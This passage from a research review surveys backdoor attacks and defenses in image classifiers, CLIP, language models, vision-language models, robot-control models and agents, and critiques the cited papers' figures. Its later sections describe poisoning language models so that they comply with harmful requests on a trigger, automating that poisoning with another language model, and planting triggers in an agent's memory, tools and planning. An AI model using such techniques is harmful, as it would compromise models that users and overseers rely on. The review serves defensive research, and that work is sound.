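Multipliers are too coarse to restore the old weights exactly. According to Li and colleagues, the model therefore has to reuse backdoor neurons to make up for the loss, and the multipliers of those neurons' filters drop close to zero. They don't prove this explanation, but they show that the first two steps are both necessary. Against *BadNets*, skipping the unlearning left the attack's success rate at 100%, while skipping the recovery removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy to 40.5%. The full method cut the success rate to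 0.2% and kept clean accuracy at 92.2%, and it removed only 41 neurons.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate fell from 96.3% to 5.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. Among the clean-label attacks, the remaining success rate was 8.9% for the label-consistent attack, 0.4% for SIG and 1.8% for feature collision. With 5,000 clean images instead of 500, accuracy dropped below 30% for two attacks, possibly because the method began to remove neurons the model needed.

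Li and colleagues tested neither Refool nor the video attack. They mention Refool once, as an example of a complex trigger, and don't cite the video attack. Their method's premise, that a model learns its normal task and the backdoor largely separately, comes from the group's earlier defenses, so the method draws more on those defenses than on any attack.

### The missing video attack

The table lists every attack in the main tests of the four defenses. The attacks in the second column use false labels or require control of the training or the model.

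| Defense | Other attacks | Clean-label attacks | Refool | 2020 video attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Attention Distillation | *BadNets*, Trojan, Blend | Label-consistent, SIG, Refool | Tested | Not cited |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | *BadNets*, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, DFST, LBA, CBA | Label-consistent, SIG, feature collision | Cited only | Cited only |
| Cognitive Distillation | *BadNets*, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, DFST, WaNet, Nashville, Smooth, ISSBA | Label-consistent, SIG, feature collision | Cited only | Cited only |
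| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | *BadNets*, Trojan, Blend, Dynamic, DFST, WaNet, AWP, LIRA, A-Blend | Label-consistent, SIG, feature collision | Cited only | Not cited |

Refool is the only attack in the table that the group developed. The label-consistent attack, which the video attack was meant to improve on, appears in all four rows.

The group may have left out the video attack because all four defenses were built for still images. But Zhao and colleagues had already shown that the attack works on photographs, so the group could have included that version.

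It's hard to predict how the defenses would have done. The video attack altered about 30 clips, or 0.3% of UCF-101, and low rates cause trouble for several of these methods. If ABL isolated 1% of the data, it would set aside roughly 100 clips, and at least 70 of them would be clean. Li and colleagues list poisoning rates of 1% or less as a known weakness of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. With 250 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, it removed a *BadNets* backdoor but also cut clean accuracy from 92.4% to 56.3%. (They give this rate as 0.05%, but 250 out of 50,000 is 0.5%.)

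This matters especially for clean-label attacks, which can't poison more than 1% of a dataset with 100 equal classes. The four defense papers avoided the problem by using CIFAR-10, where each class is a tenth of the data, and by poisoning between half and all of the target class (their stated rates were 5% to 10% of the dataset).

### Narcissus

Narcissus, the clean-label attack by Zeng and colleagues, evaded ABL in their tests.

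One possible reason is that ABL isolates more images than Narcissus poisons. On CIFAR-10, Narcissus altered 25 of 50,000 images, so if ABL sets aside its usual 500, at least 475 of them are clean, even if the isolation step works perfectly. The unlearning step would then mostly train the model to misclassify clean images. The isolation step probably works poorly as well. ABL looks for images that a model learns unusually fast, but the Narcissus trigger makes an image look like a very typical member of its class, and a model learns typical clean images quickly too.

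Li and colleagues had anticipated that an attacker might get past ABL by keeping the loss on poisoned images high, but they wrote that nobody yet knew how to do this without controlling the training. Narcissus does not need that control, though it may evade ABL by blending in with the easy images rather than by keeping the loss high.

The group's later tests also found limits to the isolation step. When Huang and colleagues used it as a detector, its AUC was 97.4% for SIG but only 56.7% for WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, and its performance depended heavily on the poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues did not test their own method against Narcissus, and neither did Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, although both papers came out after that attack.

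### A time-series attack and its defense

A later defense is much more directly connected to the generated-trigger attack on time series by Yujing Jiang, Ma, Sarah Erfani and James Bailey. All four worked with Yige Li on *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), which extends ABL to time series and tests it against their attack.

The new version replaces ABL's separate stages with a single training process. It attaches a second, small classifier to the network's early layers. These layers alone can learn a simple trigger but not the full task, so the small classifier attracts the backdoor. After each pass through the data, the method scores every example by how steeply its loss on this classifier has fallen:

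Δℓ = Σ (Lᵢ − Lᵢ₋₁) / (i − 1)², for i from 2 to n

Here Lᵢ is the loss after pass i, and the division gives earlier drops more weight. If an example's loss goes from 2.3 to 0.3 and then 0.2, its score is −2.0 − 0.1/4, or about −2.03. If it goes from 2.3 to 1.9 and then 1.6, the score is about −0.48, so the first example is more suspicious.

The 20% of examples with the steepest drops train only the small classifier, and the other 80% train the main one. The main classifier then relabels the most suspicious 1% and learns from those too. The defender discards the small classifier at the end.

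With 10% of the data poisoned, the generated-trigger attack had these success rates on three datasets of spoken digits, heart traces and hand gestures:

| Dataset | No defense | Original ABL | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 97.7% | 24.1% | 16.9% |
| ECG5000 | 98.7% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| UWave | 94.1% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

The other two time-series attacks, both from outside the group, succeeded at most 2.5% of the time against the new version. The group's own attack was harder to stop and still succeeded about one time in six on ArabicDigits.

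This defense meets two parts of the test of influence. Jiang and colleagues ran it against the earlier attack and gave the lack of defenses for time series as a reason for their work, noting that the generated triggers make detection harder. But the defense's central idea, that models learn poisoned examples fastest, comes from ABL's experiments on images, and apparently not from the attack.

In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images already have correct labels, so the method's main classifier replaces those labels with wrong ones. None of the new labels were correct for the label-consistent attack or SIG. The defense still works because a wrong label breaks the link between the trigger and the target class, and both attacks succeeded less than 0.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues tested the method against clean-label attacks only on images.

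The separation has to be very good, though. Jiang and colleagues found that fewer than five poisoned images among the supposedly clean ones noticeably raised an attack's success rate. Researchers have since turned to defending models that forecast future values. One such defense, *TimeGuard* (2026), cites the original ABL, its time-series version and the generated-trigger attack.

### Poisoned pairs of images and captions

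*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) deals with backdoors in CLIP, a kind of model that learns from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP turns each image and caption into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pairs close together. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a banana". Other researchers had shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor in CLIP by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs, a far smaller share than most attacks on ordinary classifiers need.

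A very low poisoning rate defeats many defenses, but it helps the one by Huang and colleagues, who train CLIP on the suspect data and compare each image with a random batch of 1,024. If 0.01% of the images are poisoned, a poisoned image has a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. It then has no close neighbors, because the trigger gives it features unlike those of any clean image.

Their simplest score is the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbor, with k = 16. A second score, the simplified local outlier factor, compares that distance with the same measurement for each neighbor o:

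SLOF(q) = (1/k) Σ dist_k(q) / dist_k(o)

With k = 2, if the distance is 0.9 for the image and 0.3 and 0.45 for its neighbors, the score is the average of 0.9/0.3 and 0.9/0.45, which is 2.5. An image in an evenly crowded region scores about 1.

They tested this on about 2.3 million image-caption pairs from CC3M, a public dataset collected from the web. The table shows AUCs for a patch trigger on two kinds of image network. In the clean-label version, the attacker adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention the target, "banana".

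| Network and attack | Attack success rate | ABL | Cognitive Distillation | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, altered captions | 100% | 27.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, clean-label | 95.0% | 63.5% | 48.7% | 97.1% |
| Vision transformer, altered captions | 99.8% | 29.2% | 8.4% | 96.4% |
| Vision transformer, clean-label | 19.0% | 57.8% | 50.3% | 71.5% |

The group's two older detectors, ABL and Cognitive Distillation, did badly. ABL did worse than guessing when the attacker altered the captions, perhaps because CLIP's loss on a pair depends on the other pairs in the batch. Cognitive Distillation was no better than guessing on either clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues suggest that the original captions are more varied than the attacker's standard ones, which may disrupt the search for a mask. Computing the outlier scores for the whole collection also took only 15 minutes,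 compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation.

SLOF was weakest on the clean-label attack against the vision transformer, but that attack mostly failed. A defender can also use a ResNet-50 to find the poisoned pairs and then train a different network on the rest. When Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained the ResNet-50 model, most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, with little loss of clean accuracy.

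Huang and colleagues cite Refool and the video attack as examples of earlier triggers, but again did not test their method against either. Their clean-label test follows Turner and colleagues. The method adapts general tools for finding outliers, and by the same standard as before, the group's attacks had little direct influence on it.

When the group applied its detection method to the CC3M dataset without poisoning it, they found a possible backdoor that nobody had planted. The most suspicious images included 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the same caption about a birthday cake with candles in the shape of a number. An attacker can plant a patch trigger by poisoning a smaller share of the data than that.

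Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to test whether models had learned the cake as a trigger. They searched two models for a pattern that would produce this caption's class and recovered a cake-like pattern from both. When added to ordinary photographs, it succeeded 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% on a public model from the OpenCLIP project.

The high success rates don't prove that the 798 pictures were responsible, because the search fitted each pattern to the same model it was tested on. Tao and colleagues had already found patterns that control ordinary image models whose training data had no such cluster. OpenCLIP had also trained its model on CC12M, a larger collection than the one in which Huang and colleagues counted the pictures. The best evidence for their explanation is that both patterns resemble the cake. Training a model without the cake pictures and repeating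 the search would be a stronger test.

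## What happened when several triggers were planted at once?

Many defenses rely on the shortcut assumption, which is that a backdoor leaves one unusually easy route from the trigger to a single target class. Li, He and colleagues (2024) challenged this assumption in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* by planting ten triggers in the same model. Yige Li, Ma and Yu-Gang Jiang did the work at Fudan with co-authors at Bosch, the University of Melbourne and Singapore Management University. They first posted it in January 2024 as *Multi-Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, and dblp lists the journal version under 2026.

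Neural Cleanse depends on the assumption most directly, because it looks for one class that needs a much smaller pattern than the others. Suppose all five classes of a model have backdoors, and their pattern sizes are 40, 42, 38, 41 and 39. The median is 40 and the median distance from it is 1, so the highest anomaly index is 2 / 1.4826, or about 1.35. This is below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would not flag any class, even though every pattern is small.

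Other defenses use different signs of a shortcut. Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on models learning the backdoor quickly, STRIP on predictions for triggered inputs staying unusually certain, and fine-pruning on the trigger activating neurons that stay inactive on clean images. These methods don't strictly need a single target class, but researchers had tested them almost entirely on one trigger at a time.

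### Ten triggers, three attacks

Li and colleagues combined triggers in three ways:

- **Parallel.** Independent attackers each alter a different set of training images, and the victim trains one model on all of them.
- **Sequential.** The attackers act one after another, and the model trains further after each attack.
- **Hybrid.** One attacker blends several triggers into the same image.

(Another passage in the paper describes the sequential attackers as stacking triggers on the same images, but the method section keeps the images separate.)

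The ten triggers, all from other researchers, were a single pixel, the *BadNets* checkerboard, Trojan, Blend, SIG, WaNet, a smooth low-frequency pattern, a photo filter called Nashville, the perturbed checkerboard from the label-consistent attack ("Adv"), and Dynamic, which fits a different pattern to each image. All ten used false labels, even SIG and Adv, which were originally clean-label attacks. The results therefore don't show whether several clean-label attackers could succeed together.

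Li and colleagues assigned the false labels in three ways. In All2One, every trigger has the same target class. In All2All, each poisoned image gets the label of the next class in the list, so a trigger has no single target. All2Random chooses the target at random. Its formula would allow a new random label for every image, but the high success rates make sense only if each trigger kept one randomly chosen target.

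The table shows success rates for the parallel attack on CIFAR-10. Each is averaged over the ten triggers and four networks, two convolutional and two vision transformers.

| Overall poisoning rate | Images per trigger | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

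At the highest poisoning rate, the triggers barely interfered with one another. On a ResNet-18 with a shared target, they had an average attack success rate of 97.95% when planted together and 97.96% when planted separately, although each had only a tenth as many poisoned images in the combined attack. Clean accuracy was 92.9% with all ten triggers and averaged 93.1% with one.

All2All attacks performed worst when there was little poisoned data. Li and colleagues suggest that the rotating labels disrupt the link between trigger and target. A simpler explanation may be that ten poisoned images spread over ten original classes provide only about one example of each label change.

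The Dynamic trigger still succeeded 90.3% of the time with about ten poisoned images and a shared target. It is an optimized pattern, like the 2020 video patch, so it may partly work on clean models too, but Li and colleagues don't report testing it on one.

They also planted five of the triggers in a 20-class subset of ImageNet. When the triggers shared a target and 10% of the images were poisoned, four of the five succeeded at least 85% of the time on average, but Trojan's success rate was only 31.3%. With 1% poisoned, the *BadNets* patch's success rate fell to 7.8%, while the three triggers that cover the whole image still succeeded 53% to 65% of the time.

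### When triggers overwrite or activate one another

In the sequential attack, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes through the data after adding each trigger. Newer triggers often erased older ones. The success rate of the single-pixel trigger fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after they planted *BadNets*, and to 2.5% after they planted Trojan.

According to their equations, the earlier poisoned images stay in the training set, so such rapid forgetting would be surprising. The forgetting would be easier to explain if the training data at each stage contained only the newest trigger, as when a user downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on someone else's poisoned data.

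They also report "cross-activation", in which one trigger sets off the backdoor planted with another. For example, they say that Trojan, Blend and Dynamic could all activate the *BadNets* backdoor 100% of the time, perhaps because the patterns have similar pixels. But they also seem to read the same figures as the success rate of *BadNets* itself after each later attack, and say it recovered from 45% to 100% once they had planted Dynamic. That would be a different effect, in which new training revives an old backdoor.

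The hybrid attack gives clearer evidence. Li and colleagues combined *BadNets*, Dynamic, the photo filter and WaNet by repeating

x_k = 0.25 · trigger_k + 0.75 · x_{k−1}

The last trigger has a weight of 25%, but the first has only 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 10.5%. The mixture succeeded at least 90% of the time. The filter alone activated the backdoor 96.7% of the time early in training and 52.9% at the end, while WaNet's rate fell from 45.8% to 21.4%. Even Blend and SIG, which were not in the mixture, worked for a while, but they had stopped working by the end of training.

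### Which defenses failed?

Li and colleagues tested defenses only on the parallel attack. They tried four detectors: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and the unlearning step from the group's own Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. All four detected backdoored models well when the triggers shared a target, but their scores fell by nearly 50% on All2All attacks and 40% on All2Random. The group's method did best throughout, but no detector could identify the target classes in All2All or All2Random attacks.

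The spread of targets across classes explains the results on Neural Cleanse. In All2All, the model does not assign all triggered images to one class. In All2Random, ten triggers with independently chosen targets would cover about 6.5 of the ten classes on average, so a class with a backdoor would no longer be unusual.

The next table shows how often the attacks still succeeded after five attempts to remove the backdoors. The defender had 500 clean images, and the attackers had poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10.

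| Removal method | All2One | All2All | All2Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9% | 70.3% | 86.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1% | 64.3% | 80.1% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 30.8% | 53.5% | 62.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.7% | 67.5% | 79.1% |
| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7% | 49.3% | 68.1% |

The group's Neural Attention Distillation worked best against All2Random attacks, but those attacks still succeeded 62.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by six points. Anti-Backdoor Model, which other researchers developed, worked best against All2All attacks. Its All2All result is about 58.7% in the paper's text but 49.3% in the table. The introduction lists Reconstructive Neuron Pruning among the removal methods that failed, but the removal results don't include it.

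Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which removes neurons that are especially sensitive to small changes in their weights, was the only method that came close to solving any of the three cases. It reduced the success rate of the All2One attacks to 9.7%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 85.3%.

A later paper from the group suggests that the number of triggers was not the main obstacle for this method. In *Expose Before You Defend*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested it on the same ten triggers planted one at a time, also with 500 clean images. The attacks still succeeded 9.6% of the time on average, almost the same as for ten triggers with a shared target. Fine-tuning did work less well against several triggers than against single ones, where it had left the attack success rate at 38.3%.

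Adversarial Neuron Pruning failed when the triggers led to different classes. The multi-trigger study has no test of the defenses on a single trigger with All2All labels, so its results can't separate the effect of many triggers from the effect of many target classes, which may matter more.

### How likely are several attackers?

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, argue that it is realistic for several attackers to poison the same dataset, because almost anyone can add material to a dataset collected from the web. Their argument shows that such an attack is possible but isn't evidence that one has happened. A single attacker could also plant several triggers to make them harder to remove.

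Of the three labeling methods, All2Random best represents independent attackers, because each attacker has its own target. All2All would require them all to rotate the labels in the same way. The success rates at a 10% poisoning rate also depend on the victim overlooking 5,000 altered images, most of them obviously mislabeled.

It is unsettled whether independent attackers help or hinder one another. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) found that they hinder one another. On CIFAR-10, their attackers succeeded 85% to 92% of the time alone, 45% to 49% in pairs and only 3% to 18% in a group of five. This may be partly because each attacker supplied less of the data as the group grew. But based on their settings, each of the five still poisoned about 2.4% of the data, more than the 1% per trigger that worked in the later study by Li and colleagues.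 Datta and colleagues' triggers were all made of random pixels, whereas Li and colleagues used ten very different kinds, which may be easier for a model to learn together.

Li and colleagues don't cite that work. They say that, to their knowledge, nobody had analyzed how triggers interact. Multi-trigger attacks weren't new either. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes one from 2021 whose triggers could lead to the same class or different ones.

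Alex and colleagues planted seven backdoor attacks in CIFAR-10 and six in a set of German traffic signs, each with a different target, and the models learned all of them to a reasonable degree. On the traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger that failed when planted alone succeeded more than 90% of the time when planted with the others. Against existing defenses, including the group's Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation, the attacks still succeeded 64.5% of the time on average on CIFAR-10 and 84.3% on the traffic signs.

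Their own defense, BaDLoss, did much better. It records how the loss on every training example changes over 30 passes and compares these curves with those of 250 images known to be clean. The model may learn poisoned images unusually fast or slowly, so the method looks for any difference. The defender discards the 40% of examples that differ most and trains a new model. The attacks' average success rate fell to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on the signs, with little loss of clean accuracy. But only 8% to 10% of the data was poisoned, so most of the discarded images were clean. The defender also needs access to the training data.

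### Expose Before You Defend

The group's next proposal, posted in October 2024, is for a defender who has only the model and a few clean images. It extends Reconstructive Neuron Pruning into a framework for both detection and removal:

1. **Expose the backdoor.** As in that method, the defender makes the model unlearn 500 clean images, stopping when accuracy falls to about 10% or the loss passes a limit γ of 40. This mostly spares the backdoor.
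2. **Find the target class.** The exposed model now tends to predict the target class for any input.
3. **Detect the trigger.** The defender runs Neural Cleanse on that class alone, or uses STRIP with the exposed model to find triggered inputs.
4. **Remove the backdoor.** The defender uses the recovery and pruning steps from Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

The printed formula for the first step maximizes |L − γ|. Taken literally, this would keep a low loss low, because a low loss is already far from γ = 40. But the published algorithm and the explanation show that the loss should rise.

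Li and colleagues compared this unlearning step with three other ways to expose a backdoor: training on random labels, pruning, and disturbing the weights. They scored each method by the gap between the attack's success rate and clean accuracy, divided by the success rate. If the attack always works and clean accuracy is 10%, the score is 0.9. Unlearning averaged 0.92, disturbing the weights 0.88, training on random labels 0.76, and pruning 0.64.

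They then tested the framework on CIFAR-10 with the ten image triggers, again with false labels. Exposure raised Neural Cleanse's detection rate to 100% for every attack. The original rates average 52%, though the paper prints 68%. STRIP's average AUC rose from 53.9% to 90.9%. Exposure also helped four removal methods:

| Removal method | Attack success without exposure | Attack success with exposure |
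|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3% | 6.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| Unlearning from Anti-Backdoor Learning | 37.6% | 10.7% |
| The framework's own pruning | 7.5% | 1.4% |

Nearly all of the 10.7% came from Adv, which still succeeded 94.6% of the time. The other nine attacks averaged about 1.4%.

The results on text were weaker. Li and colleagues planted six kinds of trigger in BERT, including rare words, a fixed sentence, unusual grammar and the layerwise attack from another Fudan team. They tested each on two sets of film reviews, a set of Twitter posts and a set of news articles. After the defense, the attacks still succeeded 17% to 24% of the time on average, compared with 23% to 43% after ordinary fine-tuning. On one set of film reviews, the defense beat fine-tuning by only about one percentage point. Against the layerwise attack, ONION, an older defense that deletes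 words that don't fit the sentence, did better on three of the four datasets.

### Does exposure work on several triggers?

All of these tests planted one attack per model. *Expose Before You Defend* cites the multi-trigger study only as general background on backdoors, although the same researchers had posted that study nine months earlier. The defense's second step also relies on the assumption they had criticized. If a model's triggers lead to different classes, the exposed model has no single target class to reveal.

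The journal version of the multi-trigger study mentions early tests on this problem. Unlearning followed by fine-tuning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning or Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced attack success to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. The paper includes no table of these results and doesn't specify the labels used.

*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three combinations on CIFAR-10 with two to eight triggers and four convolutional networks. The attacks still succeeded 1.9% to 4.4% of the time on average, which largely confirms the early results. But every trigger had the same target, which was the easiest case in the original study, and the defenders were given sample images containing the triggers, which real defenders rarely have.

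Other recent work doesn't settle the harder cases. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a defense that needs only a model's outputs and removes suspicious regions from each image. Its tests include multiple triggers, and its best result across all attacks was an attack success rate of 1.16%. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) retested 16 defenses, not including *Expose Before You Defend*, against one attack at a time. Neural Attention Distillation was among the best on CIFAR-100 but sharply reduced clean accuracy on the full ImageNet, where only one of the 16 defenses worked well.

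*IU* (2026) provides more evidence that many targets make a backdoor hard to remove. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation mostly lowered the success rate of its faint backdoor with multiple target classes by less than 5%.

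## How did the group's way of testing attacks and defenses change?

In the 2020 video paper, Zhao and colleagues compared their attack with one earlier attack, tested it against three defenses, and judged the results mainly by attack success rate. From 2024 on, Ma and regular co-authors built benchmarks, which run many attacks under the same conditions so that other researchers can compare them. They also moved from classifiers to language models and the systems built on them.

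*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that write text. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covered vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. *AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to do the poisoning. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language models that plan, search a memory and use tools over many steps.

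| Work | Backdoor attacks | Defenses | Models attacked | Measures besides attack success | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 video paper | 2 | 3 | 2 video networks, 1 image network | Clean accuracy, without figures | Some target-class videos |
| BackdoorLLM | 8 | 7 | 6 language models | Success without the trigger, text quality | Training data, weights, prompts or internal activity |
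| BackdoorVLM | 12, plus 2 that control the training | None | 2 vision-language models | Success without the trigger, answer quality | Training data, sometimes the training |
| AttackVLA | 3 | 7 setups | 3 robot-control models | Task success without the trigger | Training data |
| AutoBackdoor | 5 in one main test | At least 4 | 4 model families | Usefulness, stealth | Training data and fine-tuning |
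| BackdoorAgent | 7 | 1 detection signal | 11 language models | Task accuracy | The agent's planning, memory or tools |

### Success with and without the trigger

The 2020 study did not establish how often the trigger would work on a clean model. In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues included this control by measuring attack success with and without the trigger on both the original and the backdoored models. The table shows how often each model was jailbroken, meaning that it complied with a harmful request it should have refused. The figures for the backdoored models are averages over five data-poisoning attacks.

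| Model | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 21% | 26% | 33% | 84% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 11% | 16% | 10% | 90% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 34% | 32% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 84% | 83% | 58% | 89% |

On the three LLaMA models, the trigger had little effect before the poisoning and a large effect afterward, so the poisoning clearly planted the backdoor. The backdoored Mistral model complied with 89% of the requests that contained the trigger, but the original already complied with 83%, so the backdoor added only six percentage points. Without the trigger, the backdoored Mistral refused more requests than the original did, probably because the attackers' training data also included refusals. The success rate alone doesn't show either of these differences from the original model.

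The later benchmarks apply this control less thoroughly. *BackdoorVLM* reports both rates for the backdoored models, but only the rate without a trigger for the original models. It also doesn't include a model fine-tuned only on clean data. On one model, the score for image captions rose from 37.6 to about 138 after poisoning, probably because the fine-tuning also taught the model the style of caption that scores well. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the poisoning made the captions worse.

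In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues count every failed trial as a success for attacks meant only to make the robot fail. One of these, BadVLA, scored 100% against the SpatialVLA model on the LIBERO-10 tasks. But in other tests in the same paper, backdoored copies of SpatialVLA completed only 14% to 23% of those tasks when no trigger was present, so the trigger may not have caused most of the failures counted in BadVLA's score.

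The same problem affects a test on a real robot arm, where 42.5% of trials with a printed adversarial patch failed. A backdoored model on that arm completed only 60% of its normal tasks without a trigger. If a clean model also fails about 40% of the time, the patch had almost no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that natural failures make these scores hard to interpret. Their own attack, BackdoorVLA, has a stricter test because the robot must carry out a series of movements that the attacker chose.

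Feng and colleagues reported whether an agent under attack still did its job, but some of their figures can't be measuring that. In the question-answering task, the attacker wants the agent to give wrong answers. One attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded 95.8% of the time, yet the paper reports that the agent answered 56.5% of the questions correctly in the same runs. The accuracy figures may come from runs without the trigger, in which case they show only that the agent works normally when nobody triggers the backdoor.

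### Which backdoors worked?

Five of the eight attacks in BackdoorLLM poison the data used for fine-tuning. They made the four main models refuse ordinary requests between 45% and 99% of the time. They were less reliable at making a model write positively or negatively about a topic, succeeding between 5% and 92% of the time depending on the trigger and the model.

The effect of model size depended on the attack. An attack that edits a finished model's weights directly almost always worked on two small models, but on LLaMA-3-8B it succeeded only 57% to 71% of the time on two classification tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that larger models resist this attack better. Larger models were more vulnerable to another attack, which adds a false reasoning step to the worked examples in a prompt. On school mathematics problems, the smallest LLaMA-2 model gave exactly the attacker's wrong answer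 8.6% of the time, compared with 84.4% for LLaMA-3-70B. A model has to be good at following reasoning before false reasoning can lead it to the specific wrong answer the attacker wants.

That attack requires no training. The remaining one changes the model's internal activity while it runs, so it doesn't need a pattern in the input either. BackdoorLLM therefore uses "backdoor" more broadly than the group's earlier work did.

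*BackdoorVLM* compares triggers in text, in images and in both. The attacker has one of five goals:

- make the model refuse to answer
- add a fixed phrase to its answers
- make it comply with harmful requests
- replace one concept with another
- make it describe a different picture from the one it receives

With about 1% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, text triggers succeeded at least 97.6% of the time for every goal except replacing a concept, which succeeded 18% to 78% of the time. A small patch in the image mostly failed as a trigger, and forced a refusal at most 5.2% of the time. The paper concludes that these models attend more to text than to images.

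That conclusion depends partly on the amount of poisoned data. At a 5% poisoning rate, the same kind of patch made LLaVA refuse 99.3% of the time, compared with 0% at the lower rate.

When the attacker trained a model on a text trigger and an image trigger together, the text alone usually activated the backdoor and the image alone did not. The researchers then added training examples with only one trigger and a normal answer. They report that text still dominated, but one attack on LLaVA mostly required both triggers. It made the model refuse 98.8% of the time with both triggers and 9.3% of the time with the text alone.

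Text triggers also did better on robots. In simulation, BackdoorVLA made the robot carry out the attacker's movements 66.7% of the time with a text trigger, 46.2% with an object in view, and 58.4% with both. On a real robot arm, the combined trigger succeeded 50% of the time.

TabVLA, an earlier attack by Ma, Jiang and two co-authors, makes the robot open its gripper. With a visual trigger, it succeeded 94% of the time in simulation. Li and colleagues later put the same model on the real arm, where TabVLA succeeded only 20% of the time. The triggers were different, but the gap is a reason not to rely on simulation. The 2020 video attack has a similar limitation, because Zhao and colleagues inserted their patch digitally and didn't report filming a printed one.

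### Poisoning by an automated attacker

AutoBackdoor uses a language model to automate most of the attack. The language model proposes a natural phrase as the trigger, then writes pairs of instructions and answers that link the phrase to the attacker's goal. It checks whether each pair reads naturally, revises weak ones up to three times, and discards those that still fail. It then fine-tunes the victim model on the remaining pairs. The goals are to make the victim model recommend a particular company, state falsehoods, or write unfairly good or bad reviews of scientific papers.

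Li and colleagues' results on biased recommendations don't support their claim that these backdoors are more effective than handmade ones. With 200 poisoned examples, the automated attack succeeded 94% to 96% of the time on three open models, compared with 89% to 100% for attacks with handmade triggers. The automated triggers did get the highest stealth score, 5.0, while the others scored at most 3.7. This is not very surprising, because the language model had already discarded examples that looked unnatural.

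The more important result is that the attack needs so little human labor. The attacker describes a goal, and software does the rest.

### What BackdoorAgent measured

An agent reuses its own earlier work, so a poisoned document in its memory can affect its plan and then how it uses a tool. Feng and colleagues put triggers into one stage at a time and recorded every later step. The tasks were answering questions, writing code, shopping on the web and driving.

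For agents built on GPT models, they report that triggers persisted in 77.97% of attacks on memory, 60.28% on tools and 43.58% on planning. These figures are average attack success rates, which don't measure persistence directly. They would include a trigger that worked immediately but not one that survived several steps without changing the outcome.

The averages also cover less than the wording suggests, since they come from two small models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the four tasks. The planning figure reflects a single attack. The tool figure combines two attacks, which succeeded about 88% and 33% of the time. On the web task, which the averages leave out, no attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded more than 9% of the time.

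Memory attacks were still the most successful kind for four of the five model families, probably because the agent keeps retrieving the poisoned text and adding it to its context. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the average success rates were 10% for planning attacks, 55% for memory attacks and 23% for tool attacks. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current models.

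### How much data did the attacker poison?

The newer attacks usually poison a much larger share of the data than the 2020 attack, which altered about 0.3% of UCF-101. BackdoorLLM poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, 400 out of 800, for its jailbreak test. In AutoBackdoor, the automated attack reached success rates above 90% with 200 poisoned examples, or 20% of the data, and 31% to 61% with ten examples, or 1%. BackdoorVLM and AttackVLA used lower poisoning rates in their main tests, about 1% and 4% respectively.

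Attackers can more easily poison a high percentage of the data in fine-tuning because the datasets are small. A few hundred examples can be a large share, and someone who publishes a ready-made dataset controls all of it. Adding 30 poisoned videos to someone else's collection is a different situation, so the success rates from the two settings don't show whether language models are easier to attack than video networks.

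### Tests of defenses

BackdoorLLM includes the group's broadest test of defenses for language models. Li and colleagues tried seven methods on LLaMA-2-7B. One used GPT-4 to spot inputs with a trigger, which it had trouble doing. The table shows average attack success rates for the other six.

| Defense | What it does | Forced refusals | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely | 81.5% | 83.0% |
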